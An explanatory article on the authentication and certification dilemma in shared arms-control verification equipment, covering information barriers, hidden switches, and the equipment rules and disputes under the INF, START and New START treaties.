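# The authentication and certification dilemma in shared verification equipment

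## What the inspector and the host each need from the same device

The authentication and certification dilemma arises in arms control verification when one state checks another's declaration by using a device to measure a secret item. The state that owns the item, the host, will allow the measurement only if the device is safe to use and reveals nothing beyond an agreed answer. The state doing the checking, the inspector, will accept the answer only if the device reports it correctly. Certification is the process that satisfies the host, and authentication is the process that satisfies the inspector. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, of the US nuclear weapons laboratory Los Alamos, wrote in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (2012) that either task is fairly straightforward alone. Doing both at once is hard because private access to the device reassures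 the party that has it but gives the other a reason for doubt.

The problem comes from nuclear disarmament. Washington and Moscow long counted missiles and bombers but mostly did not check the warheads themselves, partly because there was no negotiated way to do so without exposing a warhead's design, according to Kowitt, Moore and colleagues in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (2026). New START, the last US–Russian treaty of this kind, expired in February 2026 and never limited warheads in storage. A treaty that limited them would need instruments to examine the warheads themselves. Proposals for agreements on AI now face a similar difficulty with computer chips. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a party that distrusts a chip's designer must check both that the chip matches its claimed design and that the design contains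 no backdoor.

### A sealed container and two lights

Suppose the host declares that a sealed container holds a warhead due for dismantlement. The inspector is not allowed to open it. A box beside the container has a radiation detector inside and a green light and a red light outside. Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described such a box, which they had jointly designed, in a working paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A germanium detector records gamma rays from the container, and software compares their energies with those of the declared material. The green light means the material is present, and the red light means it is absent or there is too little of it. The electronics then delete everything they collected. The prototypes looked for cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapon material. The hardware, software and procedures that keep the measurement inside such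 a box are called an information barrier.

The inspector sees only the light. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, expected that US inspectors using such a system would not see the detector's data or touch the equipment. In *Warhead Confirmation*, a slide talk for visitors to Los Alamos, MacArthur (2014) pointed out that the inspector could no longer see the object, the measuring system or the data, and asked why anyone should believe the lights.

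Two separate things can go wrong with the box. Its answer can be false, and it can leak. That gives four possible states:

| | The box leaks nothing | The box leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **The light is true** | Neither party suffers harm | The host loses design secrets |
| **The light is false** | A false green cheats the inspector; a false red puts an honest host under suspicion | The host loses secrets, and the answer misleads as well |

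The inspector mainly fears a false green, where the device passes an item that should fail. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) describes how a host could dismantle "hoax objects" and keep its real warheads in a secret reserve. The host could also divert only part of each weapon. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) consider a host that removes 10% of a weapon's fissile material and plants code that duplicates 10% of the detected gamma rays, so the count comes out right. The code does this only when the computer's clock is within the inspection hours. Over many weapons, the host could build up a hidden stock of fissile material.

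Leaks can be just as hard to notice, and they don't need a hidden transmitter. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, gives the example of counting time. If the box finishes sooner with a stronger source, the delay before the light comes on reveals information about what is in the container.

A host has reason to rig the device to give a false result, and an inspector has reason to design it to leak sensitive information. Each therefore distrusts any equipment the other has handled.

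### What the two words mean

The standard American definitions come from a task force of the US Departments of Energy and Defense. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), the report of one of its working groups, defines authentication as the process by which the inspector (called the monitoring party) gains "appropriate confidence" that the reported information "accurately reflects the true state of the monitored item". Certification is the process by which the host assures itself that the inspection system will not divulge any classified information about the item.

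Later documents widened both terms. A joint US–UK report from the US nuclear weapons agency (National Nuclear Security Administration, 2017) expands authentication to include assurance that nobody has altered, removed or replaced the equipment, and certification to include the host's safety and security requirements. Several of the host's offices can therefore object for different reasons. An instrument that protects every secret can still fail certification if the people responsible for the building think it is unsafe near a weapon.

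*Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper by Brotz from Sandia, another weapons laboratory, reduces both authentication and certification to checking that the equipment does what the parties agreed and has no additional function. This explains why MacArthur and his two co-authors arrived at nearly identical design principles for the two processes, with simplicity, modularity, open design and inspectable components on both lists. The host and inspector want much the same machine, but they disagree over who may have access to it without the other present.

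Some authors also apply the word "authentication" to the warhead, which causes confusion. DeLand (2013), in *Future Verification Challenges for Nuclear Arms Reductions*, uses "warhead authentication" for the question of how to be confident that a declared item is a warhead. "Confirmation" is a clearer name for this task, and MacArthur's slides separate it from the other two. The difference matters because a detector that nobody has tampered with can still apply too weak a test. If the agreed test is only whether plutonium is present, a lump of plutonium that was never in a weapon will pass.

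The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, has typically used "authentication" to refer to the validity of data. Baldwin (2014) explains the technique in *Spent Fuel NDA Project*. The instrument computes a short digest of its message, encrypts the digest with a key and attaches the result as a signature. The recipient repeats the computation and compares. A match shows where the data came from and that they have not changed since signing, but a false reading from a rigged detector would also carry a valid signature. Baldwin stresses that authenticating the data falls well short of establishing trust in the measurement, because somebody must still establish that the equipment is unaltered and that the item is what its owner claims.

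### Why the host cannot simply show the warhead

US rules illustrate what a host may need to protect. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Critical Nuclear Weapons Design Information (CNWDI) Briefing* describes a special category for secret and top secret data that reveal the theory of operation or the design of the components of a thermonuclear or implosion-type bomb. The category excludes arming and firing systems and the total quantities of fissile material and explosive, though other secrecy rules may still cover them. States differ in what they classify. Kouzes and Fuller mention that Russia classifies the isotopic composition of its weapon plutonium, which a good gamma-ray detector measures.

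Kowitt and colleagues describe two harms from disclosure. Knowledge of yield-to-mass ratios and miniaturisation techniques would help another state or group develop a weapon sooner, and an adversary able to model a state's warheads more precisely could undermine that state's confidence in its own deterrent. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* gives a more concrete version of the second concern, that the adversary could fine-tune its countermeasures.

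Treaty law also limits disclosure. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, opened for signature in 1968, commits nuclear-weapon states not to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to manufacture nuclear weapons. Article II commits non-nuclear-weapon states not to seek or receive such assistance. Neither article mentions measurements or design data, but Norway and the United Kingdom read them as covering both sides of an inspection. They concluded that unrestricted access to warheads would breach their mutual obligations, and that inspectors themselves have a duty not to gain proliferation-sensitive information. On that reading, a device that leaks such information harms a non-nuclear inspector as well as the host, because the inspector has promised not to receive it.

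The assistance clause does not cover help from one nuclear-weapon state to another. The obstacle between such states is national secrecy, which governments can choose to relax. The United States and the United Kingdom have done so since their Mutual Defense Agreement of 1958, which authorises them to exchange classified weapon information. The National Nuclear Security Administration credits the agreement with letting the two countries test verification equipment on real warheads, since a failed barrier would have exposed only what they were already allowed to share. Russia and the United States lack that protection, as do Norway and the United Kingdom.

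### Four premises

With these pieces in place, the dilemma takes the form of an argument from four premises.

1. The device must handle the secret in order to answer.
2. One device serves both parties.
3. Neither party can prove by inspection that a device has no hidden function.
4. Whoever has last private access to the device could have altered it.

The device must handle secret data because of what it measures. For nuclear waste or spent fuel, MacArthur and colleagues note, the host and inspector can share a detector's full output. With a warhead in the container, the same detector produces data that the inspector may not see. A barrier around the data helps, but Kowitt and colleagues observe that it shifts the challenge of verification from the warhead to the barrier. Their own instrument limits its handling of secret data but does not eliminate it. It never records a full spectrum, and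 only 15 of its roughly 500 components handle raw detector pulses.

The parties share one device because a private one would convince only its owner. An inspector has no reason to trust a result from a device that only the host understands, and a host will not put a warhead in front of an instrument it has not examined. The same problem applies to equipment bought commercially. Brotz argues that "host-provided" should mean that the host was the last party to have sole control of the equipment, whoever made it.

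The argument depends mostly on the claim about hidden functions. The inspector's worst fear is what the laboratories call a hidden switch, a feature that makes the equipment behave correctly under test but give altered results in real use. Geelhood, Hansen and colleagues (2001), in *Design Guidelines for Authenticable Systems*, point out that functional testing would miss such a feature unless someone compelled the host to supply the trigger. In the gamma-ray example, the clock triggers the code, so a test on any day other than the trigger date would find nothing wrong with the detector.

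Inspectors can look inside a device instead of testing it, but how much they can verify depends on its components. Kowitt and colleagues hold that no current inspection technique can confirm the absence of undeclared logic among millions of transistors with features around 50 nanometres across. Their circuit of centimetre-scale parts is far easier to check by X-ray or by cutting parts open, yet they concede that somebody could substitute a malicious component at the factory or in transit. Software is also difficult to verify. Brotz distinguishes exact comparison, in which a program must match a trusted copy bit for bit, from functional comparison, in which an analyst judges whether compiled code or a circuit layout does what the specification requires and nothing more. Exact comparison leaves very little uncertainty, but it needs a trusted copy, and the first such copy can only come from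 a functional comparison, which leaves some room for doubt. Looking back on 30 years of research, Benz and Tolk (2018) agree in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* that programmable devices make authentication and certification harder to achieve together.

Last private access is the final chance one party has to examine or alter the device without the other watching. Both parties want it, the host to make sure that nobody has planted a leak since its previous check, and the inspector to make sure that nobody has planted a hidden switch. But a party examining the device alone could also tamper with it. Vavrek and colleagues call certification a prime opportunity for tampering, because it may involve intrusive access with no inspector in the room, and an inspector alone with the device could just as well plant a leak. In practice the host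 gets last private access, and Kouzes and Fuller state that the inspector never has it before a classified measurement. The inspector relies instead on chain of custody, meaning the seals, surveillance and records that show nobody altered an item or device between two moments. MacArthur and colleagues consider chain of custody extremely difficult for an inspector to maintain inside the host's facility.

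### What follows from them

If the host is the last to have private access to the device, the inspector cannot be certain that the host did not alter it, because no later inspection can rule out tampering. The host has the same problem if the inspector has last private access. Forbidding both parties from being alone with the device after an agreed date does not help, because a hidden function could have been added earlier, when the device was designed or its parts were made.

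The two parties cannot both be certain, but they may both be confident, and the people who built this equipment never promised more than that. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues sketch a curve on which confidence approaches 100% without reaching it, while each further gain takes disproportionately more money and time. Kouzes and Fuller divide this range into five assurance levels, adapted from an international standard for evaluating computer security. Level 0 means no confidence. Level 1 is the minimum for any monitoring equipment, level 3 is the preferred standard, and level 4, which includes a systematic search for covert channels, is the highest that is economically achievable.

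The device is worth paying for only if its green light is harder to fake than a signed statement from the host. Geelhood and colleagues remark that if the inspector cannot establish that the device is credible, it would be much cheaper to trust the host's declaration about the container than to trust its declaration about the device.

How much confidence the inspector needs depends on what the host risks by cheating. Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues want the inspector to ask which methods of deception are available, how likely the host is to use each one, and what consequences the host would face if caught. They also suggest that the host should not know every check the inspector will make, and they see value in combining protections. For example, a host that tampers with a seal under a video camera must defeat both at once. Random selection also makes cheating riskier. If the inspector chooses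 one of several identical devices for use and takes another home to examine, the host cannot control whether a rigged device is the one examined. These measures make rigging a device risky enough for many purposes, although they don't prove that the device is clean.

### Whether the host gets the better bargain

Under the official definitions, the host must assure itself that the device will reveal nothing classified, while the inspector gains only "appropriate" confidence. MacArthur and colleagues call this a seeming asymmetry between total confidence for one side and something less for the other, and they give two reasons why it evens out. Most agreements are reciprocal, so a host that exploits its position on one visit will be the inspector on the next. Either party can also veto the design of the measurement system, which gives the inspector's needs the same weight as the host's.

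Reciprocity is the weaker of the two reasons. It discourages a host from making petty difficulties over access, because the host will soon want access itself. It does much less to deter secret cheating, because the other party can't retaliate until it notices. It also requires that both parties have something to inspect. Brotz points out that in a multilateral treaty a state may be an inspector and never a host; Norway, for example, has no warheads for Britain to inspect in return. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, and set the other case aside. Vavrek and colleagues assume the opposite, a host with the resources of a state, a motive to cheat and the skill to defeat most seals and locks undetected. Authentication protects the inspector in case the host is of this second kind.

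An inspector can veto a design it cannot authenticate on paper, but that veto does not help it authenticate the particular device used on the day of an inspection. The veto is also less useful to a party that needs the treaty more, because that party will be reluctant to end the agreement by using it.

Some of the imbalance would remain after any negotiation, because the device is in the host's building. The host can't prove that a chip has no hidden function any more than the inspector can, but it can test the device for emissions, shield it, and keep it after the measurement. A leak does no damage if the information can't leave the room. Information could still escape through the agreed output or its timing, though a fixed counting time would deal with Tolk's example. The inspector has no comparable way to make a hidden switch harmless without finding it. Shielding can block a trigger signal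 from outside, which is one reason Kouzes and Fuller want the barrier to work in both directions, but it can't stop code triggered at a set hour by the device's own clock.

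## Who supplies the equipment: rules and disputes under INF, START and New START

Washington and Moscow settled who would supply inspection equipment in three treaties. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited longer-range missiles and bombers. None of them asked an instrument to prove that an object was a warhead. The instruments measured the size of missiles, the position of silos and the neutrons coming from an object, and the two sides divided the supplying, operating and checking in several ways:

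| Equipment | Supplied by | Operated by | How the other party could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray system at Votkinsk (INF) | Inspector | Inspector | The host measured the beam and where it fell |
| Instant-print camera (INF) | Inspector | Host | Each side received a print |
| Neutron detectors (START) | Inspector | Host | The host examined a sample and partly dismantled each set |
| Neutron detectors (New START) | Inspector, unless both agreed to use the host's | Host | The party that did not own them examined them |
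| Camera and printer (New START) | Host | Host | Inspectors compared the print with the object |
| Satellite receivers (New START) | Host | Host, with an inspector taking part | Inspectors tested them at known positions |

### What each choice costs the other side

An inspector who brings an instrument knows where it came from, but the host has to accept it. The US and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (1989) sets out the INF rules on equipment. The host examined each item at the airport. If it concluded that an item could do something unconnected with the inspection, the inspectors' team leader could object, and both sides would record their views for their governments. The item still went back to the aircraft or into locked storage, so the host's view prevailed for that inspection.

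The inspectors also bore the risk of equipment failure. If their scales or tape measures failed through no fault of the host, the host did not have to open a container to show that it held no banned missile.

When the host supplies the equipment, it has much less reason to worry about a hidden recorder, but the inspector must worry about a false reading. The host can also prevent a reading altogether by not providing working equipment. Under New START, if the host could not produce two working satellite receivers, the inspectors noted this in their report and the inspection continued.

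One compromise is for one side to own the equipment and the other to operate it. Under INF, inspectors brought the camera, but the host's staff took the pictures, and each side kept a copy. The host controlled when each picture was taken, and the inspectors could see at once whether it was usable. START later applied the same arrangement to neutron detectors.

### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty gave each side a permanent monitoring post at the gate of one missile plant. Soviet inspectors watched a plant at Magna, Utah, and American inspectors watched the Votkinsk Machine Building Plant in Russia. Votkinsk was harder to monitor because it had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and also assembled the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. Missiles left in closed canisters inside railcars, so inspectors could not tell by looking at a railcar which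 type it carried.

The American solution was an X-ray system called CargoScan. A cable pulled the railcar past a narrow beam, and the image let inspectors measure the length and diameter of the missile's second stage, which was enough to establish whether the stage belonged to an SS-20. The memorandum restricted the image to this purpose. The image could cover the 307-centimetre cylindrical part of the second stage, with a margin of 25 centimetres at one end and 7 at the other. Within that length it could show only the strips more than 69.5 centimetres above or below the missile's centre line, so inspectors would see the edges of the stage but not the middle.

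The Soviet side could enforce these limits without relying on American software. Its staff marked where on the railcar the beam should go on and off, and attached radiation detectors to the car to record where the X-rays had fallen. They could also shield the rest of the missile and measure the beam with their own equipment. If the image went beyond the agreed zone, the inspectors had to erase it while the Soviet staff watched, and then scan again.

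All the modules were in place by mid-November 1989, and the X-ray source followed in January 1990. American experts tested the system and declared it ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of data on magnetic tape and to the procedures for joint operation and X-ray safety. Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, the American site commander, answered each objection and cited the treaty and the memorandum as his authority to use the machine, but the Soviet officials disagreed.

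On 1 March the Soviets announced that a railcar with a missile inside would leave the plant. The inspectors examined and measured it by hand, confirmed that it held a missile, and asked for a scan. The Soviets, who had not yet accepted that CargoScan was operational, refused to move the railcar into position. Both sides agreed to put the railcar in a climate-controlled building inside the American compound, where the inspectors watched it continuously while their governments considered the problem.

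It stayed there until the evening of 9 March, when plant officials announced they were taking it out at once and that more railcars would leave without a scan. Peterson declared that the Soviet side had denied the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs, and asked for the canister to be opened, which the Soviet staff did. Two more railcars carrying missiles left later that day. The inspectors examined them by hand, but neither went through CargoScan.

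Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts sent by the two governments then spent five days at Votkinsk going over the system with the site's staff. They agreed on technical and operational changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the memorandum allowed. By the end of March the system was scanning railcars.

The memorandum supported Peterson's position. It listed a magnetic-tape drive among the equipment for the American data centre at the gate and provided for permanent storage of the images there. But the Soviets controlled the railcar, so the imaging equipment they had approved in December could not be used in March without their cooperation. Their concern about tape may also have been sincere, because radiation detectors on the railcar could show where the beam had gone but not what the computer had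 stored.

The dispute did less damage than it might have because the inspectors could also measure the canisters by hand and had a right to see inside some of them. At Magna the two sides relied on such methods from the start. The Soviet Union agreed not to install an X-ray machine there, and the United States let Soviet inspectors look at and measure every missile stage above a certain size that left the plant. If the Soviet Union had later wanted an X-ray machine, it would first have had to supply design information showing that the machine could not image the excluded parts of a missile. Opening the container let inspectors see the outside of the stage, but neither side had to trust a complicated device.

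### Telling an SS-25 from an SS-20 by its neutrons

According to *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, a history of these inspections, the Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases for the SS-25, and American negotiators feared that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. They proposed measuring the neutrons that came through the canister, because the SS-25's single warhead produced a different pattern from the SS-20's three.

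The two sides first needed a reference measurement, or benchmark, which they made in the summer of 1989 using the method described in the *Memorandum of Agreement*. The Soviet side presented nine canisters of each type, and the American inspectors chose two of each. Soviet staff then took readings with the American detectors at 57 points on a grid below each canister, and at further points above and beside it. Both sides recorded and processed the data together. Afterwards the inspectors chose one canister of each type to be opened, to confirm that it held the missile named on its label.

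In later inspections the team measured up to ten of the grid points and up to four points along the top. If every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark for that point, the missile was not subject to the treaty. Otherwise, the host had to open the canister. For example, if the benchmark at one point was 200 counts, a reading from 100 to 300 would pass, while an SS-20 that tripled the count to 600 would clearly fail. This margin would be too wide to detect small changes to a warhead, but the inspectors only needed to tell one warhead from three.

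Whatever the detector showed, the inspectors could also choose one canister at each site for the host to open, which checked the detector as well as the missiles. If a host had hidden an SS-20 in one of nine canisters and fooled the detector, it would still have faced a one-in-nine chance of exposure at each inspection.

The benchmark was a template, a stored measurement of a reference item against which later items are compared. No information barrier hid the measurement, and each government kept a signed copy of the results, so the United States held a map of the neutrons coming from live Soviet warheads. The Soviet government evidently considered that acceptable. The detectors counted fast neutrons without recording a gamma-ray spectrum, so the map disclosed much less than the measurements that later systems had to hide.

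### START's rules for neutron detectors

The INF memorandum also contained a procedure for getting the detectors themselves accepted. The United States brought three, and the Soviet Union picked one to buy and had 30 days to decide whether to allow the type. START adopted a similar procedure. Its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, in *Agreement Number 34* (1995), added it to the treaty's inspection protocol as Annex 15. The steps ran as follows:

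1. **Sample.** The inspecting side delivered one of each item in the detector set, except the radioactive calibration source, for the host to buy or examine.
2. **Approval.** The host had 30 days to say whether it would permit the equipment. Until it did, the inspecting side could bring no more.
3. **Examination.** The inspecting side then brought sets to the airport where its teams would arrive. The host had five days to examine them and could partly disassemble them, but only with the owner present and without damaging them. The owner could test them afterwards.
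4. **Storage.** Up to three sets stayed at the airport in the owner's tamper-proof containers, inside a secure room.
5. **Choice.** An arriving team checked the containers and chose one set, either from storage or an additional one it had brought, which the host could also examine. It had up to four hours to do this and test the set.
6. **Measurement.** At the site, the team tested the detector again and chose the points to measure. The host's escort placed the detector and took the readings while the inspectors watched.

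The procedure dealt with last private access by using separate copies for private study and for inspections. The host could examine the sample alone for as long as it liked, especially if it bought the sample, but nobody would use that copy in an inspection. The host could examine the working sets only in front of their owner, and the inspectors' seals then protected them while they were on the host's territory.

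The host still had to assume that the working sets matched the sample, and partial disassembly could not show everything inside them. The inspectors had to assume that nobody had defeated their seals between visits, although they could bring a new set if they found signs of tampering on all the containers. START also dropped an early form of random selection, in which the host chose among three detectors.

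The operability test was simple enough to do with a pocket calculator. The team took two background counts with the calibration source at least three metres away, and these had to agree within 30%. It then put the source, which emitted about 3,000 neutrons per second, against the detector and took two more counts. The detector's sensitivity was

(mean count with the source − mean background) ÷ (counting time × flux of the source).

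The detector's reading had to come within 15% of the value the laboratory had marked on it. A damaged or desensitised detector would fail this test, but one with a hidden switch could pass, both at the airport and when the team repeated the test at the site.

### Working out the threshold

Most of these measurements were meant to show that an object was not nuclear. An air-launched cruise missile might carry a conventional warhead, for example, or the front section of a ballistic missile might hold a decoy. Such an object should add nothing to the natural neutron background. But background counts vary by chance, so the rules had to allow a margin.

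The escort took two background counts at least ten metres from the object and averaged them. If the average is *B*, the threshold is *B* + 4√*B*, rounded up to a whole number. With an average background of 100 counts, this gives 100 + 4 × 10 = 140. The escort then took two counts at the chosen point on the object. If they were 133 and 142, their average of 137.5 would round up to 138 and the object would pass, whereas it would fail with an average of 141.

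The square root appears because the standard deviation of random counts is the square root of their mean. Because the procedure compares the average of two counts with the average of two others, the standard deviation of the difference is also about √*B*. The threshold is therefore four standard deviations above background, and an honest host would fail at a given point about once in 30,000 measurements. An object that added an average of 40 counts to a background of 100 would fail about half the time, and one that added 60 would fail about 19 times in 20.

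The average background could not exceed 450 counts, which gave a threshold of 535. If the background was higher, the escort had to find another place to measure. The escort chose the place, so without this limit a host could have taken the background reading near another neutron source and raised the threshold as high as it liked.

A host could also try to hide neutrons with shielding, so Annex 15 included a test of the container. The escort put the calibration source inside and measured it from outside, then repeated the measurement at the same distance without the container. If the container reduced the reading by more than half, the inspectors recorded this in their report. The Commission's *Agreement Number 24* applied the same tests and threshold at weapons storage areas.

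### Disputes over warhead covers

The longest-running arguments in the Commission's records concern a much simpler piece of equipment, the covers that a host could put over its warheads to hide their design before inspectors viewed them. START attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, and inspectors could view the front of a missile to check that it carried no more. The cover is a basic information barrier supplied by the host. It should hide the shape of the warheads and still let inspectors count them, but a cover large enough to hide a shape might also hide an extra warhead.

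Russian inspectors raised this concern about the American Minuteman III, which could carry three warheads. In a June 1997 statement, reproduced in the U.S. State Department collection that opens with *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the United States maintained that its practice complied with the treaty but described several concessions. Its staff had lifted part of a safety screen so inspectors could see the full length of the front section. On request, they had also loosened the cords on the soft covers, which then draped over the warheads and showed their approximate size and shape.

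The U.S. government's *Unclassified Attachments to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXV* (2003) record that inspectors would see twelve objects on the front section of the Russian SS-18, and that Russia declared ten of them to be warheads. Russia agreed to a procedure for the other two, which were smaller. It would lay all the covers out on the floor for inspection before using them and let the inspectors view the front section for ten minutes. It would then remove the two objects out of the inspectors' sight while they guarded or sealed the exits. The inspectors would get a second look to confirm that these were the same objects. The escorts would then take them about 50 metres away and measure them with a neutron detector under Annex 15.

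The SS-25's cover had a rigid frame, and the inspectors wanted assurance that only one warhead would fit under it. Russia demonstrated the cover at one of its missile bases in February 2006, and the two sides recorded four dimensions, including a length of 229 centimetres and a smallest inner diameter of 87 centimetres. Under the U.S. government's *Unclassified Annex to U.S. Closing Plenary Statement for JCIC-XXX* (2007), inspectors on later visits would measure the cover again, accept differences of up to 5%, and put their seals on a cable threaded through the frame so that nobody could take it apart. After viewing the covered missile for 15 minutes, they would check that the seals were intact, then report that they had "indirectly confirmed" the number of warheads.

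That wording fairly describes what the inspectors had learned. They never saw the warhead, but they knew the size of the cover and that the cover on the missile was the one they had measured. Establishing this took a demonstration, four measurements and several seals, even for a frame without electronics.

### What New START changed

New START required the host to supply more of the equipment. Under its *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the host provided a digital camera of at least 10 megapixels, a flash, a memory card, a tripod and a colour printer. It also provided two sets of satellite receivers for confirming the position of missile silos. The inspectors still brought their own tape measures, seals, compasses, calculators, flashlights and radiation dosimeters.

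The inspectors gave up little by accepting the host's camera. They agreed on the angle with the escort, watched the escort take the picture, and could compare the print with the object in front of them. If the inspectors had used their own digital camera, the host would have had to worry about what was stored in its memory.

The receivers needed more checking, because nobody can verify coordinates by eye. Before leaving for the silo, the inspectors could test both receivers at two reference points, one chosen by each side. A reading had to fall within 12 seconds of latitude and longitude, which is about 370 metres from north to south. The inspectors then sealed the receivers in a case for the trip to the silo. The annex separately prohibited interference with the satellite signal, which can make even a genuine receiver give a false position.

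The host kept a broad right to refuse equipment the inspectors brought. It could impound an item at the airport if, "in the opinion of the inspected Party", the item could perform functions unconnected with the inspection. The team took the item home when it left, and the two governments could discuss the matter in the treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission. Inspectors could not use personal electronics at the inspection site.

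Neutron detectors were the main exception to host supply. According to the American *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the inspecting side supplied them by default, under procedures consistent with START's. The host could use its own only if the Bilateral Consultative Commission agreed. In that case the inspecting side, rather than the host, examined the equipment. The host supplied a sample and documents explaining how the detector worked, and the inspecting side had 30 days to accept or reject it. The inspectors could then partly disassemble the working sets and put their seals on them.

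The rules had a notable weakness in that they limited how often the host's detectors were tested with a neutron source. These tests took place at the first examination and then, unless the parties agreed otherwise, no more than once every two years, whereas the inspectors' own detectors were tested before each inspection. The other tests required only that background counts agree within 30%, so a detector rigged to display plausible background numbers regardless of what was in front of it would pass them. The host also supplied the neutron source, so the annex let inspectors use their dosimeters to confirm that it emitted neutrons.

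The threshold formula remained *B* + 4√*B*, but the escort now took the background reading at least 50 metres from the missile or bomber. The burden of proof was also clearer, because New START counted the warheads actually on each missile and gave the host the right to use a detector to show that an object was not nuclear and should not count. A host with a decoy on its missile therefore had a reason to want the detector to work.

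### Since February 2026

When New START expired on 5 February 2026, inspectors had not used these rules for almost six years, because the two sides stopped inspections in March 2020 during the pandemic and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry also removed the treaty's legal limits. Lewis and Stein (2026), in the arms control podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, described a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

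Those six months passed without a replacement. In August, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that no dialogue was under way (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). In November, the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to an article from a Russian state outlet (Blinova, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*, 2026). That agreement is a statement of intent, and the United States and Russia have no nuclear arms treaty in force. They therefore have no agreed list of inspection equipment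 and no right to bring any.

### Why these rules worked

Within their limits, the rules worked. In the first three years of the INF Treaty, each country carried out all 60 short-notice inspections it was allowed. CargoScan went into service within weeks of the dispute, and the Commission worked out procedures for the covers. This shows that two adversaries could agree on equipment and keep using it, although it does not prove that nobody cheated, since successful cheating would have left no record.

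One reason is that the detectors handled very little secret information. Inspections under START and New START used them mainly on objects that the host declared non-nuclear. If the declaration was true, the detector measured only natural background radiation, and the host lost nothing by letting the inspectors see the reading. The first premise of the dilemma, that the device must handle the secret to produce a result, did not apply to these readings. It applied only weakly to the INF measurements, which involved real warheads but recorded only how many neutrons came out and where.

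The detectors were also simple. They counted pulses, and inspectors could test them with a known source and work out the threshold by hand. New START allowed the electronic counter to do the arithmetic but required a manual check if the host asked for one. CargoScan was far more complicated, using an accelerator to produce an image and a computer to store it, and it caused the most serious equipment dispute described here under the three treaties. One case can't establish that complexity caused the dispute, but two of the three Soviet objections, on tape storage and X-ray safety, could not have arisen over a neutron counter.

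A simple detector could still contain a hidden switch, but the parties could tolerate that risk because the detector was seldom the only check. INF inspectors could have a canister opened, and START inspectors could look at the front of a missile and measure its covers. A host that rigged a detector would have taken a considerable risk to conceal a small number of warheads.

The task also favoured the inspectors. To pass off a warhead as a harmless object, a host had to suppress the warhead's neutrons, and the container test was meant to catch shielding. Adding neutrons would only have made the host's position worse. Under a treaty on dismantling warheads, the host would instead have to prove that a container holds a warhead, so a cheat would want to add neutrons. A neutron counter alone could not distinguish plutonium from the americium–lithium neutron source that inspectors carried to test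 their detectors.

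## Information barriers and the systems built for US–Russian use

The systems that American and Russian laboratories built to confirm that a container holds weapon plutonium mostly combined two instruments. A gamma-ray spectrometer sorts gamma rays by energy to identify the isotopes present and their proportions. A neutron multiplicity counter encloses the item and records how many neutrons arrive together. Unlike a simple neutron count, this can distinguish plutonium-240, which fissions spontaneously and emits neutrons in bursts, from an americium–lithium source, which emits them one at a time.

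Calculating the mass requires both instruments. Suppose the counter indicates 120 grams of plutonium-240, and the spectrometer gives a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 of 0.06. The item then contains 120 ÷ 0.06 = 2,000 grams of plutonium-239. The two isotopes total 2,120 grams, so the item would pass a test for more than 2 kilograms. With a real weapon component, the host may classify every number in this calculation except the threshold.

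### From the detector to the light

*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the technical requirements for such equipment that American, Russian and IAEA experts provisionally agreed on around 2000. The detectors sit in one shielded enclosure and the electronics in another, with shielded cables between them. The shielding blocks electromagnetic signals in both directions.

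Inside, two analysers turn the detectors' pulses into an isotopic ratio and a mass. Their computers have no hard drives. The programs are on read-only chips, and the measurements stay in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Another unit compares the results with the agreed thresholds and sends the outcome to the lights through a data barrier, a circuit that passes only the agreed bits and only in one direction. The operator has a few switches for choosing the type of measurement, but no keyboard.

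A separate circuit called the security watchdog cuts the power if anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, which erases the data. MacArthur (2002), in *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers*, recommends several simple protections like this instead of a single complicated one, so that no single failure can release a secret and both parties can inspect each layer. He also advises collecting as little secret data as possible.

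These protections take away most of what an inspector normally relies on. At a civilian plant, an IAEA inspector can look at the spectrum, use a diagnostic display to find out why an instrument is malfunctioning, and test the instrument on samples of the plant's own material. Behind a barrier, the spectrum is secret, and the designers left out the diagnostic display because it could leak information. The inspector can't use samples of the host's secret material either, because measuring them independently would reveal the secret. The host can offer only unclassified reference materials, which may be quite unlike the items under inspection.

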